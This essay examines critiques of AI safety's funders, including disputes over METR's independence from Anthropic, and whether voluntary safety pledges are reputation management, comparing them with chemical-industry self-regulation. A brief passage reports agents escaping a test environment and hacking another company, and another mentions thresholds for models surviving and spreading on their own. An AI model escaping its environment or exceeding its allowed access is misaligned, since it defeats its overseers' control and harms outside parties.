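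Robinson also objected to treating effective altruism as another name for AI safety. He said that AI gets the most emphasis now, but that global health and development have received much more money for many years.

Both men run organisations that exist to help the movement grow, so they are not neutral witnesses. Conference attendance is also a weak measure of recovered trust, because the people who left after FTX don't attend. Robinson's claim is still plausible, and it could be true even if nobody has forgiven the movement for FTX. A newcomer in 2026 may have been at school when the exchange failed and may have come to EA because of AI. The movement's critics had also largely moved on from FTX. The attacks that AFP described, from the White House and some Silicon Valley investors, were mostly about effective altruists' influence over AI policy.

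## The argument that AI safety's funders make its claims suspect

Two groups of critics with opposite aims think AI safety's funding is a reason to doubt its claims. Researchers in AI ethics, who mostly study the harm that current systems do, argue that a few rich donors drew researchers towards speculative catastrophes and helped the AI industry grow. Officials and investors close to President Trump argue that many of the same donors are funding a scare that will hold the industry back. Both groups mention FTX, but neither argument depends on it, because the other large donors are still giving and a much larger fortune, in Anthropic shares, may soon be donated too.

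### The case from AI ethics

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in a public dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models; she says she was fired. She made the best-known version of the ethics critics' case in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), which Wired published 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

Gebru's main claim was that research priorities follow funding. Effective altruists had concluded that preventing a machine apocalypse was the world's most pressing problem. Their career-advice charity, 80,000 Hours, put technical AI safety research and AI governance at the top of its list of careers, and their donors funded institutes, companies and student groups that taught the subject at elite universities. As an example, Gebru cited a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which advertised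 $100,000 in best-paper awards and named the FTX Future Fund as its sponsor. She had not seen awards of that size in any academic discipline.

This argument works even if every donor and researcher is sincere and every paper is correct. A field can still neglect the people AI is hurting now if nobody pays for the work that would help them.

Gebru also claimed that money given in the name of safety had made AI more dangerous. OpenAI's founders promised to build AI that benefits everyone, and in 2020 the company's GPT-3 model set off a race to build larger language models. Anthropic, which called itself a safety company, had raised $704 million, most of it from Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype), Dustin Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Meanwhile the models were producing hateful text, disinformation and abusive images.

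The evidence for this second claim is weaker. Gebru connected OpenAI to effective altruism partly through Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, who helped to fund it and had spoken at the movement's conferences, but speaking at a conference doesn't make their funding the movement's. One of her own examples also seems to point to ordinary commercial pressure instead. OpenAI dropped its ban on sharing realistic generated faces on social media after a competitor, Stability AI, called such measures paternalistic. Still, *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a later leader from The Economist published in Hindustan Times, supports the general point. It admires much about the movement but concedes that effective altruists who helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic probably sped AI up by creating more competition.

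Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later widened the argument to a bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that they needed a single word because the same people kept appearing in several of these movements. One was Nick Bostrom, a founder of longtermism whose Oxford institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru said she was mainly interested in the eugenics angle of the push to build artificial general intelligence. These connections help explain how a small group could set an agenda, but they have no bearing on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

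The argument depends heavily on whether safety money displaced other work or added to it. If Moskovitz had never heard of AI risk, he would more likely have bought malaria nets than paid for studies of biased software, so much of his AI money probably took nothing from AI ethics. But the two fields do compete for conference slots and legislators' time, which are limited. When a critic of Gebru's essay reposted it on the EA Forum, one commenter said Gebru was wrong to think that investors' interests had captured safety research, and that the best way to prove her wrong would be to work on the harms she had described.

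### The case from Washington

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI and crypto czar, said that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had taught them to. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups that warn about AI or want strict rules for it. Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion to a handful of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most. She concluded that the movement was top-down and had no real grassroots.

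A good version of this argument doesn't assume a conspiracy. Most people can't judge the dangers of AI for themselves, so they rely on experts, think tanks and journalists, and become more confident when several of these agree. But if one donor funds all three, sources that look independent may be closer to a single source. A senator who hears the same warning from each will count it three times and be overconfident, even if everyone involved is honest.

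Sacks claimed much more than this, and his evidence doesn't support it. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money". The two countries differ in many other ways, including what their media may publish. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. If donors had bought American opinion, one would expect Americans to be more worried about extinction. The $1 billion also covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, so some of it paid for technical research that the public never sees. Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work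 on both.

The attacks grew harsher in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about extinction and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026), citing Axios, describes a White House memo that called effective altruism catastrophist, globalist and sectarian. According to the Khaleej Times, the memo also accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", a jab at their concern for farmed animals. In a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), Trump wrote that people who say AI will destroy the world would turn out to be working for others who don't have America's interests at heart, but he didn't name those others.

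By then some of the alarm came from events that no donor had arranged. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer, whose 1972 essay inspired the movement, points to OpenAI's disclosure in July that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. Singer is hardly neutral, but nobody disputes that the incident happened. A critic could still say that AI companies profit from sounding dangerous, but that objection is about the companies' motives and has little to do with Moskovitz's grants.

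### Who has money in Anthropic

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. According to Forbes India, the stake was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025. Early that year, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle to direct any large gain to charity and, as Tuna put it, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no part of OpenAI, although their foundation gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017.

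Moving the shares means the couple can no longer get richer from them, but the foundation will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. For a grantee that depends on the foundation, this matters about as much as it would if Moskovitz still held the shares himself.

Almost all of the couple's grants go through Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs and which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. By late 2025 the couple had given away more than $4 billion. The largest share went to global health, and most of the money did not go to AI. Some AI safety organisations still depend on them heavily. The *Funders* page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI's progress, lists about $34.6 million in grants from Coefficient between March 2025 and October 2026, including a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026.

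Anthropic's own staff may soon give far more. All seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. In early 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated these pledges at about $37.8 billion, using a $380 billion valuation and a Forbes estimate that each founder held roughly 1.8% of the company. At the closing price on the day Anthropic listed in November, the same percentages would make the pledges worth about $130 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because new shares have diluted the founders' holdings. The pledges also leave largely open when the money will arrive and who will get it.

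Some of these people have personal ties to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both the charity evaluator GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. The Standard reports that Karnofsky was also once Dario Amodei's roommate. Dario Amodei says he is not part of the movement, but he has signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of his income, as have fellow co-founder Jack Clark and employee Amanda Askell. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

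Karnofsky himself has described where this could cause trouble. He led the work on the 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. In a post about the policy, he noted that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

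### The dispute over METR

METR, the nonprofit that helped devise the first frontier safety frameworks, has the most at stake here of any evaluator. In September 2026 Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators lasting access inside AI companies, and suggested METR for Anthropic. On 14 September Kevin Bass (2026), a Substack author, replied on X that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that Bass's post had nearly 5 million views within days, and said that Protos had not verified the claims. Sacks told Amodei to stop pretending that METR was independent, according to Protos' *Amazon’s $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF*.

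Bass argues that Moskovitz's foundation owns Anthropic shares, that it also funds METR, and that METR therefore can't risk saying anything that would hurt Anthropic. The evidence supports some of these claims much better than others.

| Bass's claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares | Moskovitz says the shares are "entirely in our foundation" | None |
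| The shares are worth more than $7.7 billion | Forbes put the holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, and 0.8% of the May 2026 valuation is $7.7 billion | "Up to" makes this a maximum, and Bass presents it as a minimum |
| They are most of the foundation's portfolio | The maximum value is very large beside the $10.1 billion of assets in the foundation's latest available tax filing | The filing doesn't list Anthropic by name; if the other assets kept their value, even $7.7 billion would be a little under half |
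| The foundation and Coefficient fund METR | Protos reports that both do | METR names neither among its supporters, but says there are many others it doesn't list |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | Anthropic and other companies give METR free use of their models | METR says it has never taken money from an AI company |

The payroll claim is false as far as anyone has shown. Bass makes it by treating money from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares as money from Anthropic. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not gone to Coefficient. This correction is fair but doesn't settle much, because Coefficient advises the foundation that holds the shares.

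METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes’s quick takes*). It now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs. It also promises that its reports on companies will disclose any conflict of interest it couldn't remove. In 2024 it returned its predecessor's FTX grant, saying the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

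METR's supporters are also more varied than Bass's account suggests. They include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* points out that others, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have close links to effective altruism. METR raised $71 million in six months in 2026, so it would probably survive losing any one of its smaller donors. But outsiders don't know how much each donor gave, so they can't tell whether METR could survive losing its largest.

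Pooled funds are a harder problem than anything in Bass's post. METR takes money from Longview's pooled funds and from the Astralis Foundation, and Transformer expects both to receive donations from Anthropic employees. If an employee gave Longview $10 million for AI safety and Longview's staff later granted some of it to METR, the grant might well comply with the wording of METR's ban, because the employee did not direct it. METR's budget would still depend partly on Anthropic's share price. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, the trading firm that bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024. These donors are as relevant as Moskovitz if the concern is whose wealth rises with Anthropic's, although their gifts are not gifts from the firm and nobody has shown that any of them influenced a report.

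Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Judging by what it has disclosed about its funding, METR meets this standard. Individual reviewers are harder to judge because METR has hired from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and people who leave a start-up often keep shares in it. By mid-October, six METR employees were working inside Anthropic with the right to publish without Anthropic's prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

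Another weakness of Bass's theory is that nearly any finding would confirm it. Under the theory, a METR report that an Anthropic model is safe could be read as protecting the shares, and a report that it is dangerous could be read as feeding the "doom" that Bass says drives up interest in Anthropic's products. A fairer test would be whether METR treats Anthropic more gently than OpenAI or Google when it finds similar problems. Bass's post doesn't make that comparison.

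### What a funding tie can show

The two groups of critics disagree about politics, but their argument has roughly the same structure:

1. A few donors pay for much of the AI safety work that happens outside the companies.
2. Those donors would gain, in money or in influence, if people believed certain things about AI.
3. Researchers who depend on a donor tend to reach conclusions that suit the donor, or the donor picks researchers who already agree.
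4. So people should put less trust in what AI safety researchers say.

The first premise is true of some organisations and much less true of others. Epoch AI has received tens of millions of dollars from one funder. The Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, although it says donors have no control over its reporting. But a lot of safety research happens inside AI companies and government institutes, where Coefficient doesn't pay the salaries.

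The second premise needs more care than critics usually give it, because "alarm about AI" covers some claims that would help Anthropic and others that would ruin it. If Anthropic's share price were driving the research, one would expect donors to favour the view that AI is very dangerous and that careful companies should build it, but not to pay for campaigns to make every company, including Anthropic, stop. There is some evidence of this pattern. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer quotes an EA Forum user who predicts that donors from the AI industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

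A refusal is weak evidence by itself, because funders turn down most of the groups that ask and Coefficient may simply think PauseAI's methods don't work. The evidence would be stronger if Coefficient kept turning down critics of Anthropic while funding equally strong critics of OpenAI. Transformer's article is a small piece of evidence on the other side. Coefficient is the publication's main funder, yet the article reports Elmore's accusation, lists Anthropic's ties to effective altruism and discloses the conflict.

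The third premise is plausible, mostly because of how donors choose what to fund. Someone who already thinks AI could kill everyone will apply for a grant to study that, and a donor who agrees will fund it. The bias is hard for the researchers themselves to notice because nobody has to change their mind or distort a result. Disclosing the funding does little to fix it, because readers still can't see the studies that nobody funded.

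The conclusion goes further than the premises allow. A funding tie is a reason to check a claim, but it can't replace the check. If METR says that a model can complete a certain task, other people with access to the model can try the same task, and the result won't depend on who funds METR. Forecasts and estimates of the chance of extinction are harder to check because no experiment settles them, so it makes more sense to trust those less because of who funds their source.

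Many people who warn about AI don't depend on these donors either. Alan Turing raised the possibility of machines taking control in the 1950s, before any of the donors were born. Geoffrey Hinton, a longtime academic whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. They could be wrong, but grants don't explain their views. If money is enough to discredit a claim, it also discredits Sacks's accusation, because he is a venture capitalist with close ties to an industry that would gain from lighter regulation and is spending hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI more capable.

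The part of the argument that holds up is narrower than either group of critics wants, but it matters. Shared funding can leave some questions unasked, including Gebru's about who is being hurt now. It can also make it risky to criticize a particular company. A young researcher who hopes for a grant from Coefficient, a job at Anthropic and a reference from someone who has worked at both has good reasons to be polite about Anthropic, even if nobody asks them to be.

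### How far the FTX comparison holds

Bass's post gave several observers "SBF flashbacks", as Protos put it. The resemblance is partly real, because in both cases a great deal of charitable money rests on the value of one young company. Many AI safety groups planned around Bankman-Fried's fortune in 2022, and some are now planning around Anthropic's. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project at SecureBio, suggested that donors give sooner, because a large amount of Anthropic money might arrive the following year and make their gifts matter less. SecureBio is now one of Anthropic's outside evaluators.

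Bankman-Fried and Anthropic both also won trust by claiming a moral purpose. Bankman-Fried said he was making money to give it away, which made people less inclined to ask how he was making it. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that effective altruism attracts the very rich because it lets them treat the pursuit of wealth as a service to humanity, though the article adds that this isn't true of everyone who holds the philosophy. Anthropic argues that because somebody will be at the frontier of AI, careful people should be there. That might be correct, but a company that simply wanted to sell AI would also want people to believe it, so outsiders shouldn't take the stated purpose as evidence of good conduct.

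The largest difference is that FTX stole from its customers. Protos, which otherwise compares the two, notes that nobody accuses Amodei of secretly taking billions of dollars in deposits. Anthropic has paying customers, and its shares now trade on a public exchange. If the shares fell by 90%, charities would lose a lot of expected money, but they could probably keep what they had already received. Kaufman made this point about donations from employees, who legitimately own their shares, so a bankruptcy estate would have no claim like the one FTX's grantees faced. Charities can prepare for a fall in the share price by keeping reserves and finding other donors, but in 2022 they couldn't prepare for a fraud they didn't know about.

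In one respect, Anthropic's money creates a worse problem for AI safety than FTX's did. Bankman-Fried ran a cryptocurrency exchange and his grantees studied AI, so they had little professional reason to examine his business, and nothing they published about AI was likely to affect its value. They could do honest research even though the money turned out to be stolen. An evaluator funded by Anthropic wealth, even indirectly, would be judging the company its funding comes from, which may make it harder to be honest about that company even if the money is clean.

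## The argument that safety pledges are mostly reputation management

AI companies have a motive to look careful, no matter who funds outside researchers. A reputation for safety helps a developer win customers, recruit staff and persuade governments to hold off on strict laws. Sceptics think this motive explains most of the companies' safety pledges.

The argument can hold even if everyone involved is honest. A developer writes the rule, runs the test that determines whether the rule applies, loses money if the result requires it to stop, and may rewrite the rule. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that well-meaning people in this position will still end up with weak rules, because a company that pauses loses ground to competitors that don't. She compares this with accounting in the United States, where an independent board writes the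 rules for public companies and a federal regulator oversees the board. AI developers still write their own safety frameworks, even where the law now requires them to have one.

Testing gives a company a chance to bend a rule without openly breaking it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's RSP, said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model was over a threshold, it might have had to slow down at ruinous cost. Karnofsky added that he didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls, and his account doesn't show that anyone got a test result wrong. It is fairly good evidence that the pressure existed, although it also supported his argument for loosening the policy.

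A company can also make a promise out of self-interest and keep it. A restaurant that advertises its clean kitchen to attract diners may well have a clean kitchen. Customers want AI that is reliable and follows instructions, so a lot of safety work pays for itself. The sceptics' argument applies mainly where safety conflicts with profit, for instance when a delay would cost billions and most of the danger would fall on people who aren't customers.

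### Why a pledge is weak evidence of sincerity

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. Sincere and insincere companies can both make such a statement, so it does little to help outsiders tell them apart.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Imagine 100 AI companies, of which 30 are sincere, meaning they would accept a real loss to prevent a disaster. An outsider who knows only this should be 30% confident that any given company is sincere. Suppose that 90% of the sincere companies and 80% of the insincere ones sign a safety pledge. That makes 27 sincere signatories and 56 insincere ones, so a company that signs has a 27 in 83 chance of being sincere, or about 33%. The pledge raises the outsider's confidence by only about three percentage points.

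Suppose instead that 60% of the sincere companies and 10% of the insincere ones take an expensive step, such as giving up a profitable release. Then 18 of the 25 companies that take the step are sincere, or 72%.

| What the company can do | Sincere companies that do it | Insincere companies that do it | Chance it is sincere if it does | Chance it is sincere if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a pledge | 27 of 30 | 56 of 70 | 33% | 18% |
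| Take a costly step | 18 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 72% | 16% |

How much an action should change an outsider's belief depends on how much likelier a sincere company is to take it than an insincere one. For the pledge this ratio is 90 to 80, or 1.125, and for the costly step it is 6. Even if pledges were independent of each other, it would take about fifteen to change an outsider's belief as much as one costly step. Real pledges aren't independent, since a company that signs one for the publicity will probably sign the next. More than half of the Seoul signatories had already signed the White House commitments.

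The last column of the table helps explain why so many companies sign. Once nearly everyone has made a pledge, a company that refuses looks worse (18% instead of 30%), so even one that doesn't care about safety has a reason to join.

A defender of the pledges would dispute the 80% figure. Publishing a detailed framework takes staff time, commits the company to running tests, and gives journalists something to quote later. If only 40% of insincere companies would do that, a published framework would raise the outsider's confidence from 30% to 49%, much more than a promise that took no effort could. Nobody has measured the true figure, and much of the disagreement about pledges comes from different guesses about it.

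A sincere company may also fail to keep its word. Suppose an outsider is 72% confident that a company is sincere. Suppose also that, under heavy commercial pressure, sincere companies keep a promise half the time and insincere ones a tenth of the time. The chance that this company will keep its promise under that pressure is then about 39%.

### From greenwashing to safety-washing

Since the 1980s, environmentalists have accused companies of "greenwashing", or advertising small green gestures to distract from the damage they do. In the late 2010s, when technology companies were publishing AI principles and setting up ethics boards, critics adapted the word to "ethics washing". Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, used it in 2019 to describe ethics debates that industry organised to delay regulation.

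Safety-washing means presenting a company as safer than its conduct warrants. Critics of ethics washing were mostly concerned with bias, privacy and surveillance, but many people who accuse AI developers of safety-washing worry about the same catastrophes the developers say they worry about. Some of them called responsible scaling policies safety-washing soon after the first one appeared.

An accusation of safety-washing needs evidence that a company's conduct falls short of its image. Even the most careful company in the industry may be safety-washing to some degree if it promises a lot and does only most of it, while a developer that promises little and does little isn't, however dangerous its models are. The accusation doesn't require an intent to deceive, since employees may sincerely believe the company's account of itself.

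### Campos on risk management

Siméon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, made one of the earliest detailed criticisms of these policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). He objected even to the name, because "responsible scaling" implies that the company will keep building larger models, before anyone has run the tests meant to determine whether it should. He suggested "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead, with a note on every policy that it was not a recommendation for what governments should require.

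His main objection was that the policies left out the first step of ordinary risk management. In other dangerous industries, an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable, considering both the likelihood and the severity of harm. It then lists what could go wrong, estimates each risk, and makes changes until the total is low enough. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactors to be designed so that core damage would occur no more than once in 10,000 years. In its first RSP, Anthropic went straight to capabilities that might be a sign of danger, and described a model at ASL-3, the highest level it had then defined, as "unlikely" to be able to survive and spread on its own.

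Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a thousand. If the event happened anyway, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky. He made the same complaint about a proposed threshold for bioweapons, which a model would cross if it made most people with a life sciences degree about as capable as specialists with PhDs. Without a stated level of acceptable risk, there is no way to say why the threshold should require this effect on most graduates rather than a tenth of them.

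These probabilities are much harder to supply than to request. Engineers know how a reactor works and how it can fail, but nobody understands a large language model that well, so a developer required to publish a number might well make one up. Others can at least try to reproduce the result of a test of whether a model can complete a certain task. Campos answered that a developer that cannot show a risk is acceptable has failed at risk management. He also noted that nuclear engineers began estimating the chances of rare accidents in the 1970s, when they understood such accidents poorly, and improved with practice.

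Campos also attacked what he called the white knight clause, which lets a company press ahead with a dangerous system because less careful competitors would otherwise build one first. Every company thinks it is one of the good ones, so any of them could use the clause. Anthropic had included only a weak version, for extreme emergencies, but he worried that ARC Evals was offering developers the stronger one.

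Some of his other claims are much less well supported. He reported that forecasters and safety researchers he had asked put the annual chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system at several percent, and as high as 5%. He didn't say how many people he asked or how he chose them, and people he knew were probably more worried than most.

His complaint about vague thresholds has held up. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it couldn't make a strong case that the risk was high either. It chose to apply the stronger safeguards in such cases, but no outsider could have used the thresholds to show that it was required to.

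Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed in a reply to Campos's post that the existing policies were insufficient. He thought the real disagreement was whether writing such policies into law would make stricter laws easier or harder to pass later. He expected it to be easier, because AI's growing economic importance would keep bringing lawmakers back to the subject. Campos thought there was too little time for that, and that policymakers would accept a weak version because it seemed to offer safety without any sacrifice. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea of these policies, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that they meaningfully reduced risk but were no substitute for regulation.

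Both Hubinger and Campos were partly right. California, New York and the European Union acted within three years, as Hubinger would have expected. But as Gallagher points out, these rules mostly require companies to publish and follow frameworks whose content is largely left to them, which is close to what Campos feared.

### The prediction that companies would drop their promises

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recounts. They argued that training a frontier model costs so much that a developer depends on investors and on the companies that supply its computing power. Those backers won't keep funding a developer that might refuse to release the models they paid for. In their view, even a company whose leaders care a great deal about safety therefore has to act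 much like one that only wants profit, or it will fall behind and become irrelevant.

This claim is stronger than the claim that pledges are cheap talk, because it also applies to sincere companies. But it goes a bit too far, since some backers have accepted limits on profit. OpenAI's early investors accepted a cap on their returns, and Anthropic's accepted the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Hermle and Leicht's answer was that such limits last only until they get in the way. OpenAI did drop its cap in its 2025 restructuring, but Anthropic has kept its trust.

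They also argued that public pressure was too weak to enforce the policies, since Meta had never published one and its AI business hadn't suffered. But two months earlier, at the Seoul summit, Meta had promised to publish one. It must have had some reason to make that promise, even if only to avoid the embarrassment of being left out.

Gallagher considers the prediction confirmed, because Anthropic dropped its original pause commitment in February 2026. Hermle and Leicht deserve credit for making a public, dated forecast about the company that had gone furthest in promising to stop, but it concerned only one promise. Gallagher also describes cases in which OpenAI, Google and xAI appear to have evaded or ignored their own rules, but working out how often companies break promises also requires a count of the ones they kept.

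The count also has to focus on promises that are expensive to keep. Suppose a company makes 20 promises, of which 16 cost it almost nothing and four become expensive. If it keeps the 16 and drops the four, it will score 80% on a compliance study, even though Hermle and Leicht correctly predicted what would happen to the four. Their prediction was about inconvenient promises, so a company would refute it by giving up a large profit to keep its word, but not by continuing to run a bug bounty.

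After Anthropic rewrote the RSP, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that he had never trusted the policy and asked readers to remember that he had been right to call it empty. One reader looked for an earlier statement in which he had called it that and couldn't find one, though another remembered him making predictions of this kind to Anthropic staff and others at a 2024 conference. A spoken prediction is reasonable evidence for the people who heard it but much weaker evidence for everyone else.

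Yudkowsky also told people to judge his cynicism only by how things end up, and not to count a promise the company hasn't yet had to keep as evidence against him. This is partly reasonable, but an unbroken promise could still be broken next year, so his rule lets events prove the cynic right but hardly ever wrong. Calling a pledge "empty" is also a stronger claim than calling it "insufficient". A policy that leads a company to protect its models better for two years has had some effect, even if the company later abandons the part about stopping.

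### Evidence from the chemical industry

AI companies have made these promises for only a few years, but other industries have done so for decades. The best evidence on whether such promises change behaviour comes from Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry set up in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the programme.

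Responsible Care, as King and Lenox describe it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, had a lot in common with a frontier safety framework. It consisted of ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so in principle a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

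In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox published a study based on the reports of toxic releases that American factories had been required to file with the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms over ten years, including three years before the programme began. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and scored each facility by how far its pollution was above or below that level.

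The firms that joined the programme tended to be larger and better known, and they polluted more than similar firms. After joining, they did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler version of the analysis they improved more slowly, by a statistically significant margin. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between firms. But that method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had made members worse, and more confident that it hadn't made them better.

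Some of their other results make this harder to interpret. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and non-members began improving faster after 1990, possibly because the programme drew attention to the companies that had stayed out. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The models explained only a small part of why some firms improved more than others.

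King and Lenox thought a programme like this could work as a "smoke screen". Without it, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, which would help outsiders identify the careless ones. Once they all adopt the same code, they look alike. The pledge in the worked example has the same problem, but here the shared pledge also replaces behaviour that would have told outsiders more. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three related problems: bad performers may join to hide among good ones (adverse selection), members may sign and then not make the effort (moral hazard), and companies may benefit from a better reputation that others worked for (free riding).

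The industry's representative replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the programme's old codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party checks. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a later study of the programme, reports that outside certification became mandatory for all participants in 2005. Campos had asked for an example of an industry that strengthened a weak voluntary scheme within five years. Responsible Care did get stronger, but the certification rule took about sixteen years.

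### Later studies, and how far they apply to AI

Later economists worried that the results could be biased because companies choose whether to join. If struggling firms join to get help, members will look bad even if the programme works, while firms that already planned to clean up and join for the credit will make it look good even if it does nothing. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data from 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001.

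Their method relied on firms joining as a whole but polluting plant by plant. Suppose that regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then becomes cheaper for Dow, because it has already done some of the work, which makes its Louisiana plant more likely to end up in the programme. The New Jersey rules don't directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to be due to the programme. The method works only if lessons from one plant don't make it much easier to clean up another, which the economists checked with statistical tests.

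In a working-paper version of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which used a slightly smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution compared with equivalent plants of non-members. In several versions of the analysis, joining raised members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, adjusted for plant size, by 7% to 9%. Average air pollution on this measure was falling by about 6% a year, so the increase offset roughly a year of progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also considered King and Lenox's output data too noisy to support firm conclusions. They still agreed with King and Lenox's main conclusion, and it is more credible because they reached it by a different method.

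Voluntary programmes don't always fail, though. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), some researchers find such programmes quite effective at reducing pollution, while others find them useless or even harmful. Responsible Care itself may have done better on safety than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, also studied its effect on accidents, which cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Other economists list this work among the studies that found an improvement.

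If both results are right, the likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people, in ways that are hard to see. By the same logic, AI developers would probably do better on promises to prevent failures that would embarrass them or drive away customers than on promises about risks that fall mainly on strangers or may not show up for years.

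The two industries also differ in big ways. The public hardly distinguished one chemical company from another, so a careless firm could benefit from the reputation of the rest. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, and journalists and researchers look closely at every major release, which makes carelessness harder to hide. But AI developers have no public record as complete as the emissions reports that chemical companies had to file by law, and King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Breaking a promise may also be more tempting in AI. An AI developer that stopped training for a year might lose its place in the industry, a risk chemical companies didn't usually face when they paid for cleaner equipment.

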